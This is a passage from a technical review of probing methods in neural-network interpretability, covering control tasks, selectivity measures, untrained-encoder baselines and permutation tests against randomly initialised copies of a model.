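Exchanging the labels gives a better baseline than guessing. A Dyck probe with 24% accuracy would look informative next to the 9% expected from guessing, but it might have detected only the position. The control also checks the data split. Jiang kept all positions of a string on the same side of the split. If the split had been by position, a probe might have used some positions in a string to predict the exchanged labels of the others.

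However, the control scores do not measure the probes' capacity, because the test strings were new and their exchanged labels followed no rule that a probe could have learned from other strings. Even a far larger probe should have stayed at the same floor.

### Labels for single questions

Zhang and colleagues studied vision-language models that produce a few "latent" vectors between processing an image and answering a question about it. Training pushes these vectors to resemble the relevant part of the image. To test whether the vectors encode the answer, the researchers trained linear probes on five versions of the model. The probes predicted the correct letter (A to D) using either the activations from which the model produces its answer or the latent vector that it feeds back into itself.

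The control assigns each of the 191 test questions one of four letters at random, with equal probability. Each question occurs only once, so this is the same as randomising the label of each example, and the expected control accuracy is 25% for any probe.

Another problem is that the control draws letters with equal probability, while the real answers are uneven. A is correct for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23. Always answering A, the majority baseline, gives 37% accuracy on the real labels but an expected 25% on the control. Shuffling the real letters would have kept the imbalance in the control. The probes on the fed-back vector scored between 32.5% and 41.9%, close to the majority baseline, which supports the paper's conclusion that this vector carries little of the answer. At the answering position, the weakest of the five probes scored 48.7%, which is 24 points above uniform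 guessing but only 12 above the majority baseline.

A single random draw is also unreliable with so few questions. The paper reports selectivity below 10 points for every probe on the fed-back vector, including the one that scored 41.9%. That probe's control must therefore have scored above 31.9%, more than two standard errors above 25%. Averaging over many draws would have brought the control's score closer to its expected value.

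Wang and colleagues trained one probe to predict, from the beginning of a sentence, whether the next verb is singular or plural. For the control, they assigned a random label to each distinct final token, so beginnings that end in the same token share a label. Labelling each whole beginning at random would have left control accuracy at chance, because no beginning appears in both the training and test sets. The same final tokens do appear in both, and the final token is a plausible shortcut because it alone predicts the verb's number with 84.7% accuracy.

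### Selectivity below zero

Selectivity is negative when a probe learns the random labels better than the real ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas found this on a task about judging causes, where the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.524 on the real labels and a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control. The scores on different subsets of the questions had a standard deviation of 0.053, so the negative sign may be due to chance. The best interpretation is that the probe failed to detect the property.

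Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity for grammatical distance and depth in both models at every stage of training, so the result is not due to chance. Negative selectivity of this kind measures how hard one task is relative to another, and the representation can still contain a good deal of information about the harder task.

The sign does not matter for some purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted to know when in training the decodability of each property rises fastest. The control scores changed very little over training, so subtracting them mostly shifted the whole curve down and left its steepest part at the same point in training.

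### Selectivity above one

When probes are scored by R², a negative score on the control task raises selectivity. In Wang and colleagues' probes for how probable a token or sequence is, this pushed some selectivity values above 1, the highest possible R².

Suppose the control targets have variance σ², and the control probe has found no rule that carries over to the test set. Its predictions still vary, with variance v, because it has fitted accidents of the training data. If predictions and targets are unrelated and have the same mean, the expected squared error is σ² + v, which gives

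R² = 1 − (σ² + v)/σ² = −v/σ².

If v is 0.3σ², the control R² is −0.3. A real R² of 0.8 then becomes a selectivity of 1.1.

In this situation, overfitting raises selectivity. A heavily regularised control probe predicts roughly the mean, so v is near zero and selectivity is close to the real score. A probe that fits more noise has a larger v and therefore a higher selectivity. In an ordinary control task, a probe that is better at storing labels has a lower selectivity. A researcher who used the R² version to choose between probes could therefore pick the one that memorises more. Counting negative control scores as zero would prevent this.

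### Differences, ratios and error reduction

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a difference, while Kokot and Poelman's is a ratio. For numeric properties, such as the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, Kokot and Poelman use the mean squared error (MSE) and compute

(control MSE − real MSE) / control MSE.

This is the share of the control probe's error that the real probe avoids. In terms of R², it equals (real R² − control R²) / (1 − control R²), so it cannot exceed 1. Overfitting on the control labels still raises this share, though less than it raises the plain difference. In the example above, the share is 1.1/1.3, or 0.85.

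The same idea works for accuracy: (real − control) / (1 − control) is the share of the control probe's mistakes that disappear with the real labels. The three measures can rank the same results differently. The table applies them to two of Kokot and Poelman's languages, with control accuracies worked back from their ratios, and to two of Hewitt and Liang's probes on ELMo:

| Probe | Real | Control | Difference (points) | Ratio | Error reduction |
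|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type, English | 97.3% | 49.9% | 47.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Question type, Japanese | 82.6% | 39.9% | 42.7 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| Part of speech, one-layer MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Japanese has the highest selectivity of the seven languages when measured by the ratio, but it falls behind English by the difference and much further behind by error reduction. The ratio is high because the control scored ten points below the 50% that shuffled labels should give. A low control score raises the ratio by both increasing the numerator and shrinking the denominator.

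The two ELMo probes also swap ranks under error reduction. The bilinear probe for dependency edges has the larger difference and ratio, but the MLP for parts of speech avoids a much larger share of its control's mistakes. When the control's accuracy is near 100%, the difference in points can only be small, and error reduction corrects for this.

Thresholds do not transfer between tasks either. Kokot and Poelman suggest that a ratio above about 0.5 indicates genuine linguistic patterns. With two equally common labels and a control at 50%, any accuracy above 75% meets that threshold. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe, at 97.2% against a control of 71.2%, has a ratio of only 0.37, and even a perfect score would have raised it only to 0.40. Readers can compute whichever measure they need if a paper reports both accuracies.

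### A different meaning for the same program

Random labels can be easier or harder to learn than real ones for reasons unrelated to the encoder. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) reduces this problem by replacing random labels with a second set of meaningful labels.

Researchers trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, with commands such as "move" and "turnRight". Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text left out the states in between. They then trained probes to predict those intermediate states, such as the direction the robot is facing, from the transformer's activations. The probes became more accurate as the transformer's training progressed.

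This alone does not show that the transformer tracks the robot. Its activations might contain only a record of the commands so far, and the probe might learn from its training labels what each command does. Jin and Rinard therefore assigned new meanings to the commands, worked out what the same programs would do under these meanings, and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the same activations.

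Suppose "move" and "turnRight" exchange meanings, and the robot starts facing north. After "turnRight, move, move" it faces east under the original meanings. Under the new ones it steps forward once and turns right twice, so it faces south. If the activations held only the list of commands, a probe would have to work out the robot's state itself in both cases, and the two should be about equally hard. The probes were less accurate under the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the transformer's activations represent the original meanings, not only the program text.

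The argument depends on which alternative is chosen. If "turnLeft" and "turnRight" exchanged meanings, the robot's new direction would be a mirror image of the old one. A probe could then read the original direction from the activations, reflect it, and do well on the control even though the transformer had tracked the robot. The alternative also has to be a complete set of rules that a researcher can apply to every example. Such rules are easy to write for a small programming language, but English has no second grammar that researchers could use to annotate the same sentences.

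## Why probes do well on untrained networks

A researcher can also randomise the encoder instead of the labels. An untrained encoder has the architecture of the network under study but random weights, so it cannot have learned anything about language. Probes on these encoders still score far above chance. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, reached 93.8% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging with an untrained recurrent network, about three points below their best trained one.

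### How random layers keep information

The simplest random layer multiplies a word's vector e by a matrix W of random numbers, so each number in the result We is a mixture of all the numbers in e. If We has at least as many numbers as e, the mixing is almost certainly reversible, meaning some matrix V satisfies VWe = e for every e. A linear probe with weights AV on We then gives the same output as a probe with weights A on e, because AVWe = Ae. Training can find the weights AV from the labels, even though W has nothing to do with the task.

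Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This removes some information, but a wide layer usually has enough numbers to make up for the loss, and the nonlinearity can even help the probe. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, draw on Thomas Cover's 1965 result that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into a space with many dimensions. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the test error of linear probes on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% when the probes used the random features of an untrained image network.

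A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and updates a state h. Without the nonlinear function, the update is hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Ueₜ, where eₜ is the current word's vector and W and U are random matrices. Substituting the earlier states gives

hₜ = Ueₜ + WUeₜ₋₁ + W²Ueₜ₋₂ + …

Each distance from the current word has its own matrix, so the state depends on word order. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" lead to different states. A linear probe can separate the terms if the state is long enough. With word vectors of 300 numbers and a state of 1,000, it could in principle recover all three words of "dog bites man" exactly. In longer sentences the terms overlap, but a probe may still be able to tell which word from a limited vocabulary came just before the current one.

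Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they feed a signal into a fixed random network, the reservoir, and train only a simple readout on its states. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) traces the method to a 2001 report by Herbert Jaeger and a 2002 paper by Wolfgang Maass and colleagues. Jaeger's echo state networks need the influence of old inputs to fade. This usually happens if all eigenvalues of W are below 1 in absolute value, so that repeated multiplication by W shrinks a vector. The standard measure of such a network is its memory capacity, and measuring it amounts to a probing experiment on an untrained network. *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes memory capacity as how much of the variance of past inputs a trained readout can recover.

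Nikolaou and colleagues prove that untrained transformers also give different prompts different final vectors. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. To rule out the first case, they construct one choice of weights that separates the prompts, if necessary by making an attention head copy the first token at which the prompts differ.

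### Four training tasks and an untrained encoder

Zhang and Bowman tested which training task helps an encoder learn the most about syntax. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in the state, on four tasks: predicting the next or previous word (language modelling), translating English into German, generating a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought) and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, except for translation, where the largest had 5 million. For the untrained encoder, they drew all weights, including the word vectors, at random between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the biases to zero.

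The probes were MLPs with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. One task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had, and the other was to predict which of 1,327 "supertags" it had from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours. In "the dog chased the cat", the supertag of "chased" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning that it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its right and another on its left. Supertags therefore depend more on context than parts of speech do.

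Zhang and Bowman trained each probe on all of the annotated training sentences, on a random 10%, and on a random 1%, which is about 400 sentences. The table compares the untrained encoder with a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. It shows results for the better of two random initialisations of the untrained encoder and for the best layer of the language model. The baseline assigns each word the tag it has most often in the probe's training data.

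| Task | Probe data | Most frequent tag | Untrained: word vectors | Untrained: first LSTM layer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 100% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| POS | 10% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| POS | 1% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| CCG | 100% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| CCG | 10% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| CCG | 1% | 62.3% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

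With all the data, the untrained LSTM layer trailed the language model by about 3 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it trailed by more than 20 points on both. With that smaller sample, the untrained encoder did worse than every trained encoder when each was judged by its best layer. It also fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline, though by only 0.3 points on supertags.

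The amount of probe data changed the ranking of encoders. With all the data, the untrained encoder scored slightly higher on supertags than the best left-to-right language model (85.4% against 84.9%), probably because the untrained encoder also had access to the words that follow. With 1% of the data, the left-to-right model was ahead, 76.2% to 62.0%. A researcher who used only the full dataset might have concluded that the left-to-right model had learned nothing useful about supertags.

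### Memorising combinations of words

Zhang and Bowman argue that the probe on the untrained encoder identifies a word and its neighbours from the vector, and memorises which tag went with each combination in the training data.

The untrained encoder's word vectors are random, so a probe on them can only learn a tag for each word separately, and its accuracy is close to the baseline when there is plenty of data. The first LSTM layer mixes in the neighbouring words, which lets the probe learn, for example, that "walk" is a noun after "the". This raises part-of-speech accuracy by 3.6 points with all the training data but lowers it by 5 points with 1% of the data, or 400 sentences. Accuracy drops because most word combinations in the test set never occur in those sentences, and because mixing gives a word a different vector in every context, which makes it harder to recognise. A trained encoder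 can give nouns similar vectors, so a probe needs only a few hundred sentences to learn what they have in common, and the language model's part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 2 points.

This explanation requires that the probe can identify the neighbours. To check, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict, from a single state, which of about 1,000 medium-frequency words stood a fixed number of places away. The untrained encoder outperformed all the trained ones. Its first layer was better for immediate neighbours and its second layer for more distant words.

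The results are more convincing together than separately. The drop in accuracy with less data is evidence against the LSTM architecture producing grammatical features without training, which could otherwise explain the high accuracy with all the data, because a probe should need less data to find such features. The success in identifying neighbouring words is evidence against random states being hard for a probe to use, which could otherwise explain the drop. However, like a control task, the neighbour test uses separate probes, so it shows only that memorising combinations of words was possible.

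*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) tested the memorisation account more directly by removing test items that a probe could get right by recalling a training item. This left about 3% of the part-of-speech test tokens in the Penn Treebank. On these, an MLP probe reached 84.3% with trained BERT and 48.8% with an untrained copy, compared with about 97% and 83% on the full test set. But when probes judged whether two words are linked by a dependency, the untrained copy still reached 80.1% after the filtering, against 86.7% for trained BERT, so memorising repeated items explains little of that score.

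Probes on trained encoders can memorise combinations of words too. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) recovered the next word from one of BERT's layers 62.3% of the time, from a vocabulary of more than 8,000 words. They argue that outperforming an untrained encoder does not prove that a representation contains linguistic structure, because the trained encoder may only store the neighbouring words in a more useful form.

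### Properties of whole sentences

Two other papers from the same period tested which sentence properties a probe can recover from a random encoder. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, devised ten tasks to test for such properties. Their best untrained encoder was a bidirectional LSTM that builds a sentence vector by taking the maximum of each dimension across all the words. Wieting and Kiela later ran the tasks on a similar random LSTM, with different word vectors and a linear probe. In both papers only the LSTM was random, and its input was word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text.

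| Task | Average of word vectors (Conneau) | Untrained LSTM (Conneau) | LSTM trained to translate (Conneau) | Random LSTM (Wieting and Kiela) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% | 94.1% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 86.6% |
| Subject singular or plural | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 76.2% |
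| Two adjacent words swapped? | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 55.2% |
| Two clauses swapped? | 54.8% | 68.3% | 75.4% | 63.1% |
| One word replaced? | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% | 49.7% |

Random encoders do best on properties that depend mainly on which words are present. Averaging the word vectors, which discards word order, works about as well for tense as either LSTM. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb form appeared in both the training and test sets. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe could rely on those.

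A random LSTM does better than an average on properties that depend on word order, because it mixes in each word differently according to its position. Training usually adds more on these tasks. The LSTM trained to translate gained 10 points on the sequence of phrases and 7 on swapped clauses.

The last row is harder to explain. In this task, the probe must detect whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another, such as "a ploy" with "a spoonful". The new word can be anywhere in the sentence, so knowing the positions of words should not help. Conneau and colleagues inferred that the architecture must have "priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". But Wieting and Kiela found that their random LSTM performed at chance on this task.

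The 73.3% is doubtful for other reasons too. Six of the seven LSTMs that Conneau and colleagues trained with the same way of combining words scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, whatever their training task. None of the LSTMs that used the last state instead scored above 56%. The score may therefore come from taking the highest values rather than from sensitivity to odd words. Wieting and Kiela found one such problem on other tasks. Software pads shorter sentences with zeros so that it can process sentences of different lengths together. If the maximum includes these zeros, any negative maximum becomes zero, and a sentence's vector then depends on which other sentences are in its batch. Wieting and Kiela did not test whether this explains the result for replaced words.

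Wieting and Kiela also compared random encoders with trained ones on ten practical tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of reviews. The best of three random methods on each task scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on annotated sentence pairs. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela randomised the word vectors as well, the random encoders lost 5.4 points on average, so much of their success came from the trained word vectors.

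### What the comparison measures

The difference between a trained encoder's score and an untrained one's measures how much the training helped this probe, with this amount of data. The difference reflects only the training of the parts the researcher randomised. Zhang and Bowman's comparison includes the effect of training on the word vectors, while the comparisons of Conneau and colleagues and of Wieting and Kiela exclude it.

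The difference in probe accuracy between trained and untrained encoders does not measure how much information a representation contains. Conneau and colleagues trained one LSTM to reproduce its input sentence, which it can do only if its sentence vector preserves the words. Yet a probe on this vector identified which of the 1,000 words was present only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the untrained LSTM. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the trained encoder stores the words in a complex form that the probe cannot easily read. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) offers another possible explanation for weak results on word identity in encoders such as BERT, which may represent useful features of the surrounding words more strongly than the words themselves.

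Training can improve a network while barely changing its probe scores. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that generates molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, although only the trained one could generate good molecules. The paper concludes that the probes were insensitive to what the network had learned, and that their high scores are not evidence of chemical knowledge.

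The difference also depends on the amount of probe data, so a single training size can mislead. Voita and Titov combine several sizes into one number, the online codelength. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. With K possible labels, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels using log₂ K bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both sides then retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until the receiver has all the labels.

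With 45 tags, encoding a label takes 5.5 bits at first, but only 0.15 bits once the probe gives it a probability of 0.9. If a probe learns quickly from a representation, the code is therefore short. Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo's first recurrent layer, where a two-layer MLP had an accuracy of 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on the control task. The code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 kilobits long for the control task. Codelength also separated trained from random encoders when their accuracies were similar. Ray Choudhury and Kalra reply that, on large datasets, ordinary accuracy can also separate them once the repeated items are removed.

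There is no established number of training examples below which a probe can only read out what the encoder has learned. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for one in learning theory without success. In their own experiments, the most restricted probes often did no better than baselines without context, and their results varied widely. Plotting probe accuracy at several training sizes avoids having to choose a single size, and would show whether an untrained encoder catches up with a trained one only when the probe has a lot of data.

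## Testing a trained network against random copies of itself

An untrained network's probe score depends on its random weights. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six networks that process EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The probe scores of two untrained copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average. On one task, telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, one copy had an AUROC of 0.857 and another had 0.741. A trained network that scored 0.80 would look worse than the first copy and better than the second.

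*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares a trained network with many random copies of itself. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

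The paper gets a similar result from a BERT with entirely random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes such weak correlations, but it does not help when a probe on a random network scores far above chance. In that case, researchers need to know how other random networks score.

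### Counting the copies that do as well

The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, and measures it on the trained network. Call this score T. The researcher then makes B copies of the network with random weights, trains the same kind of probe on each copy with the same labels, and records the scores T₁, …, T_B. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1).

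The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of the random copies. If that is true, the trained network is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), in the top two with probability 2/(B + 1), and so on. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05 will therefore do so wrongly at most 5% of the time, however many copies there are. The number of copies only limits how small p can get:

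| Copies that score at least as high | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.059 |

With 20 copies, the trained network has to beat all of them to reach the 5% level. With 100, up to four copies can do at least as well as the trained network. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives the same arithmetic for a test with 20 label shuffles.

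With very few copies, p can be large even when the evidence is strong. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compared a pretrained EEG network (AUROC 0.793) with three random copies (0.691, 0.696 and 0.687). The formula gives p = 1/4, although the gap is more than 20 times the standard deviation of the copies. Reporting the size of the gap as well as p is therefore useful.

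Training several networks also helps. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, used the activations of small GPT-2 models to predict people's brain activity while they read or listened to language. On two of four benchmarks, all five models trained on simple English stories scored higher than all three models with random weights. There are 56 ways to divide eight scores into groups of five and three, and only two separate the groups completely, so the exact p-value is 2/56, or 0.036. But a comparison of the means, corrected for the twelve tests in the paper, gave p = 0.145. Three random copies are too few to estimate precisely how much scores vary between random copies.

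Testing many layers separately requires more copies. If a researcher tests each of BERT's 12 layers and uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, a layer needs p ≤ 0.05/12 (about 0.0042), which requires at least 239 copies. Alternatively, the researcher can run a single test that compares the trained network's highest score across all layers with each copy's highest score.

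The test only detects trained networks that score unusually high. Conneau and colleagues trained an LSTM to reproduce its input, and it did far worse on word identity than an untrained one. It would get a p-value of 1 against 100 untrained copies, even though training had changed its representations a great deal.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random copies.

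The first is the sentiment of IMDb film reviews. The researchers averaged BERT's token vectors over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. All layers of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. At the usual 5% level, this means that at least five of the 100 copies did as well as trained BERT at each layer. The gap between the trained network and the copies grew in the later layers, so training may have had an effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

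The second task is part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences from a news corpus. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly higher than the random copies. BERT's advantage over the copies was also much smaller than its advantage over a majority baseline. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers. A random copy can then score as high as the trained network because both contain the information.

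This result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's, whose untrained network scored more than 20 points below the trained one when the probe was trained on about 400 sentences. The two studies used different encoders, tag sets and probes, so it is unclear which difference matters.

For the third task, the researchers ran place names through Pythia-160m and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. This time they kept the trained embeddings in every copy and randomised only the transformer blocks, the layers that process the embeddings. R² was about 0.45 before the first block and fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of the random copies. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

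The paper concludes that the network "eventually learns to encode space explicitly beyond the geometry inherent in the embeddings". To support this, the trained layers have to exceed the embeddings' R² of 0.45, not just the random copies' 0.38. If the trained blocks passed the embeddings along unchanged, R² would stay at 0.45 and still be well above 0.38.

### What to randomise

Researchers build a null model, a system without the mechanism under study, to see what scores their method gives when that mechanism is absent. *The Dead Salmons* lists several null models, and the choice among them can determine whether training seems to matter.

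| Null model | Question it can answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training any part of the network raise the score? | Trained embeddings alone may explain the difference |
| All weights random except the embeddings | Did training the blocks raise the score? | Random blocks may destroy information that the embeddings contain |
| One block random | Does the score depend on what this block learned? | Later blocks receive inputs unlike any they were trained on |
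| Activations rotated | Does the result depend on individual neurons? | A linear probe scores the same before and after |
| Step-0 checkpoint (the weights before training) | What did this training run change? | There is only one copy, and its weights may differ in scale |

Randomising all the weights can lead researchers to overestimate what the blocks contribute. In the place-name experiment, a copy with random embeddings would lack the geographical information in the trained embeddings. If probe accuracy were higher on the trained network than on this copy, a researcher might attribute to the blocks information that was already in the embeddings.

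*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison to find out what pretrained blocks contribute to finding the words in a sentence that answer a question about it. It compares a network with frozen pretrained blocks to one with frozen random blocks, and trains the token embeddings of both on the task. The random network can therefore adapt its inputs to its blocks, which gives it a better chance than fixed embeddings would. But training the embeddings also changes the pretrained network's representations, so they are no longer those of the original network.

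Results from randomising a single block are harder to interpret. A transformer block adds its output to its input, so information can bypass a random block. A small drop in the score therefore does not show that the original block had learned nothing relevant. A large drop at a later layer may only mean that the blocks in between could not process unfamiliar input properly. Probing directly after the random block avoids this second problem.

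A rotation multiplies each activation vector by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which changes every coordinate but preserves all lengths and angles. A linear probe can undo this, as it can undo a reversible random layer, by using the weights AQᵀ instead of A. AQᵀ has the same overall size as A, so ordinary weight decay penalizes both equally. The probe therefore scores the same on every rotated copy as on the original, and the formula gives p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1 however much the network has learned, which makes training look worthless. Rotation suits claims about single neurons, since it mixes each neuron with all the others.

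Some developers publish the step-0 checkpoint, the exact starting point of a training run, along with the trained network. Each run has only one such checkpoint, so a test that uses it as the only random copy cannot give a p-value lower than 1/2. Training also changes the size of the weights, which could affect a probe's score regardless of what the network has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models with their step-0 checkpoints and with copies whose weights were redrawn from normal distributions with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, rather than probes. The usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders were often similar for trained and random networks. The redrawn networks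 resembled the trained ones more than the step-0 checkpoints did, and Heap and colleagues suspect this is because of the size of the weights. If the same holds for probes, training would appear to help more in a comparison with step 0 than in one with redrawn weights.

Some architectures also work badly with random weights. A transformer computes attention scores as dot products of vectors with d numbers each. It usually divides these scores by √d, because a sum of d random terms grows roughly in proportion to √d. Google's Gemma 4 31B omits this division. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that in a randomly initialised Gemma, each token attends almost entirely to a single other token. The paper therefore rejects the random Gemma as a test of what the architecture can do without training, and uses a random GPT-2 instead. A trained network may beat a copy like the random Gemma only because the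 copy is defective.

It is also worth checking that the randomisation reached every weight. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* did this by comparing each set of weights in its random encoders with the pretrained checkpoint.

### When training adds almost nothing

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a trained network and its random copies are equally good, because the test may have too little data to detect a difference. To claim that training adds nothing, researchers have to show that any difference is small.

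*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compares pretrained networks that process brain scans with untrained copies. Probes predicted which site a scan came from with a score of 0.956 on an untrained network, 0.948 on one pretrained on brain scans and 0.926 on one pretrained on CT scans. An equivalence test over 200 data splits showed that the untrained network's score was within 0.05 of each pretrained network's. Three untrained copies averaged 0.973 with a standard deviation of 0.006, so the result was not due to one lucky set of weights. Two other untrained architectures averaged 0.916 and 0.987. The paper limits its conclusion to the two pretrained networks it tested and leaves open whether pretraining adds information about the site in others.

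In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network on all eleven properties tested, not just drug-likeness. The gap was largest for the molecule's flexibility, and the untrained copy was slightly ahead on size and weight. All eleven properties can be calculated from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input.

Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance in this study, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52. This shows that the probes trained on the correct labels had found real information about the molecules, but not where that information came from. The researchers used only one untrained copy, so they could not measure how much such copies vary. They also compared it with the trained network only on a random split of the molecules. They repeated the trained network's probes on a harder split, in which test molecules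 had different core structures from the training molecules, but did not repeat the comparison.

### Finding an altered sentence

In other cases, probes on random networks score well above chance but far below those on a trained network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found this in a test of whether language models can report on their own internal states. A model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers add a vector to its activations at every word of one sentence. The model then has to say which sentence it was. The researchers also train a linear probe to predict this from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

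The researchers used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector. Chance is one in nine, or 11.1%.

| Checkpoint | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

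With shuffled labels, the probe at step 0 scored 11.3%, so the 37.2% reflects a real trace of the alteration. The trace reaches the last token because attention carries activations from earlier tokens to later ones, even with random weights. Training raised the probe's accuracy to 98.3% early on, when the model's own answers were still at chance.

Rubin and colleagues then tested whether the trace depends on the prompt, which includes instructions saying that a sentence may be altered and a question about which one. They removed the instructions and the question, and used three networks with new random weights. When they added a vector eight times the typical length, a probe found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time directly after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Without alteration, the scores were 11.5% and 10.9%.

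They conclude that a model can succeed at this task by using an easily read trace, without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The random networks show that such a trace can arise without training, but not that the trained model relies on it when it answers.

In the experiment without a question, even when the researchers altered nothing in the trained model, the probe picked the sentence they had assigned as the target 14.3% of the time directly after the list and 14.1% of the time 256 tokens later. They calculated that chance would rarely produce scores this high, and could not explain them. With an alteration of strength eight, the trained model's score at 256 tokens was also 14.3%, lower than the random networks' 21.5%. Rubin and colleagues do not conclude from this that training weakened the trace, because the trained model's control was faulty.

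### When random copies stay at chance

*The Dead Salmons* suggests testing a property that a linear probe cannot read from the input tokens, as a useful contrast to its own three tasks. Truth may be such a property. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to tell true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

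Whether an animal is a mammal depends on facts that are not in the sentence. A language model can learn them from its training text, while a probe on a random copy would have to learn them from its own labels. These probes could not learn them from the labels they had, and Bao and colleagues conclude that the "truth direction" they found comes from pretraining.

The comparison shows that the perfect scores depend on pretraining, but it doesn't show that the probes detect truth in general. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B beat chance on only four of six topics.

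## Baselines that see only the word or the input layer

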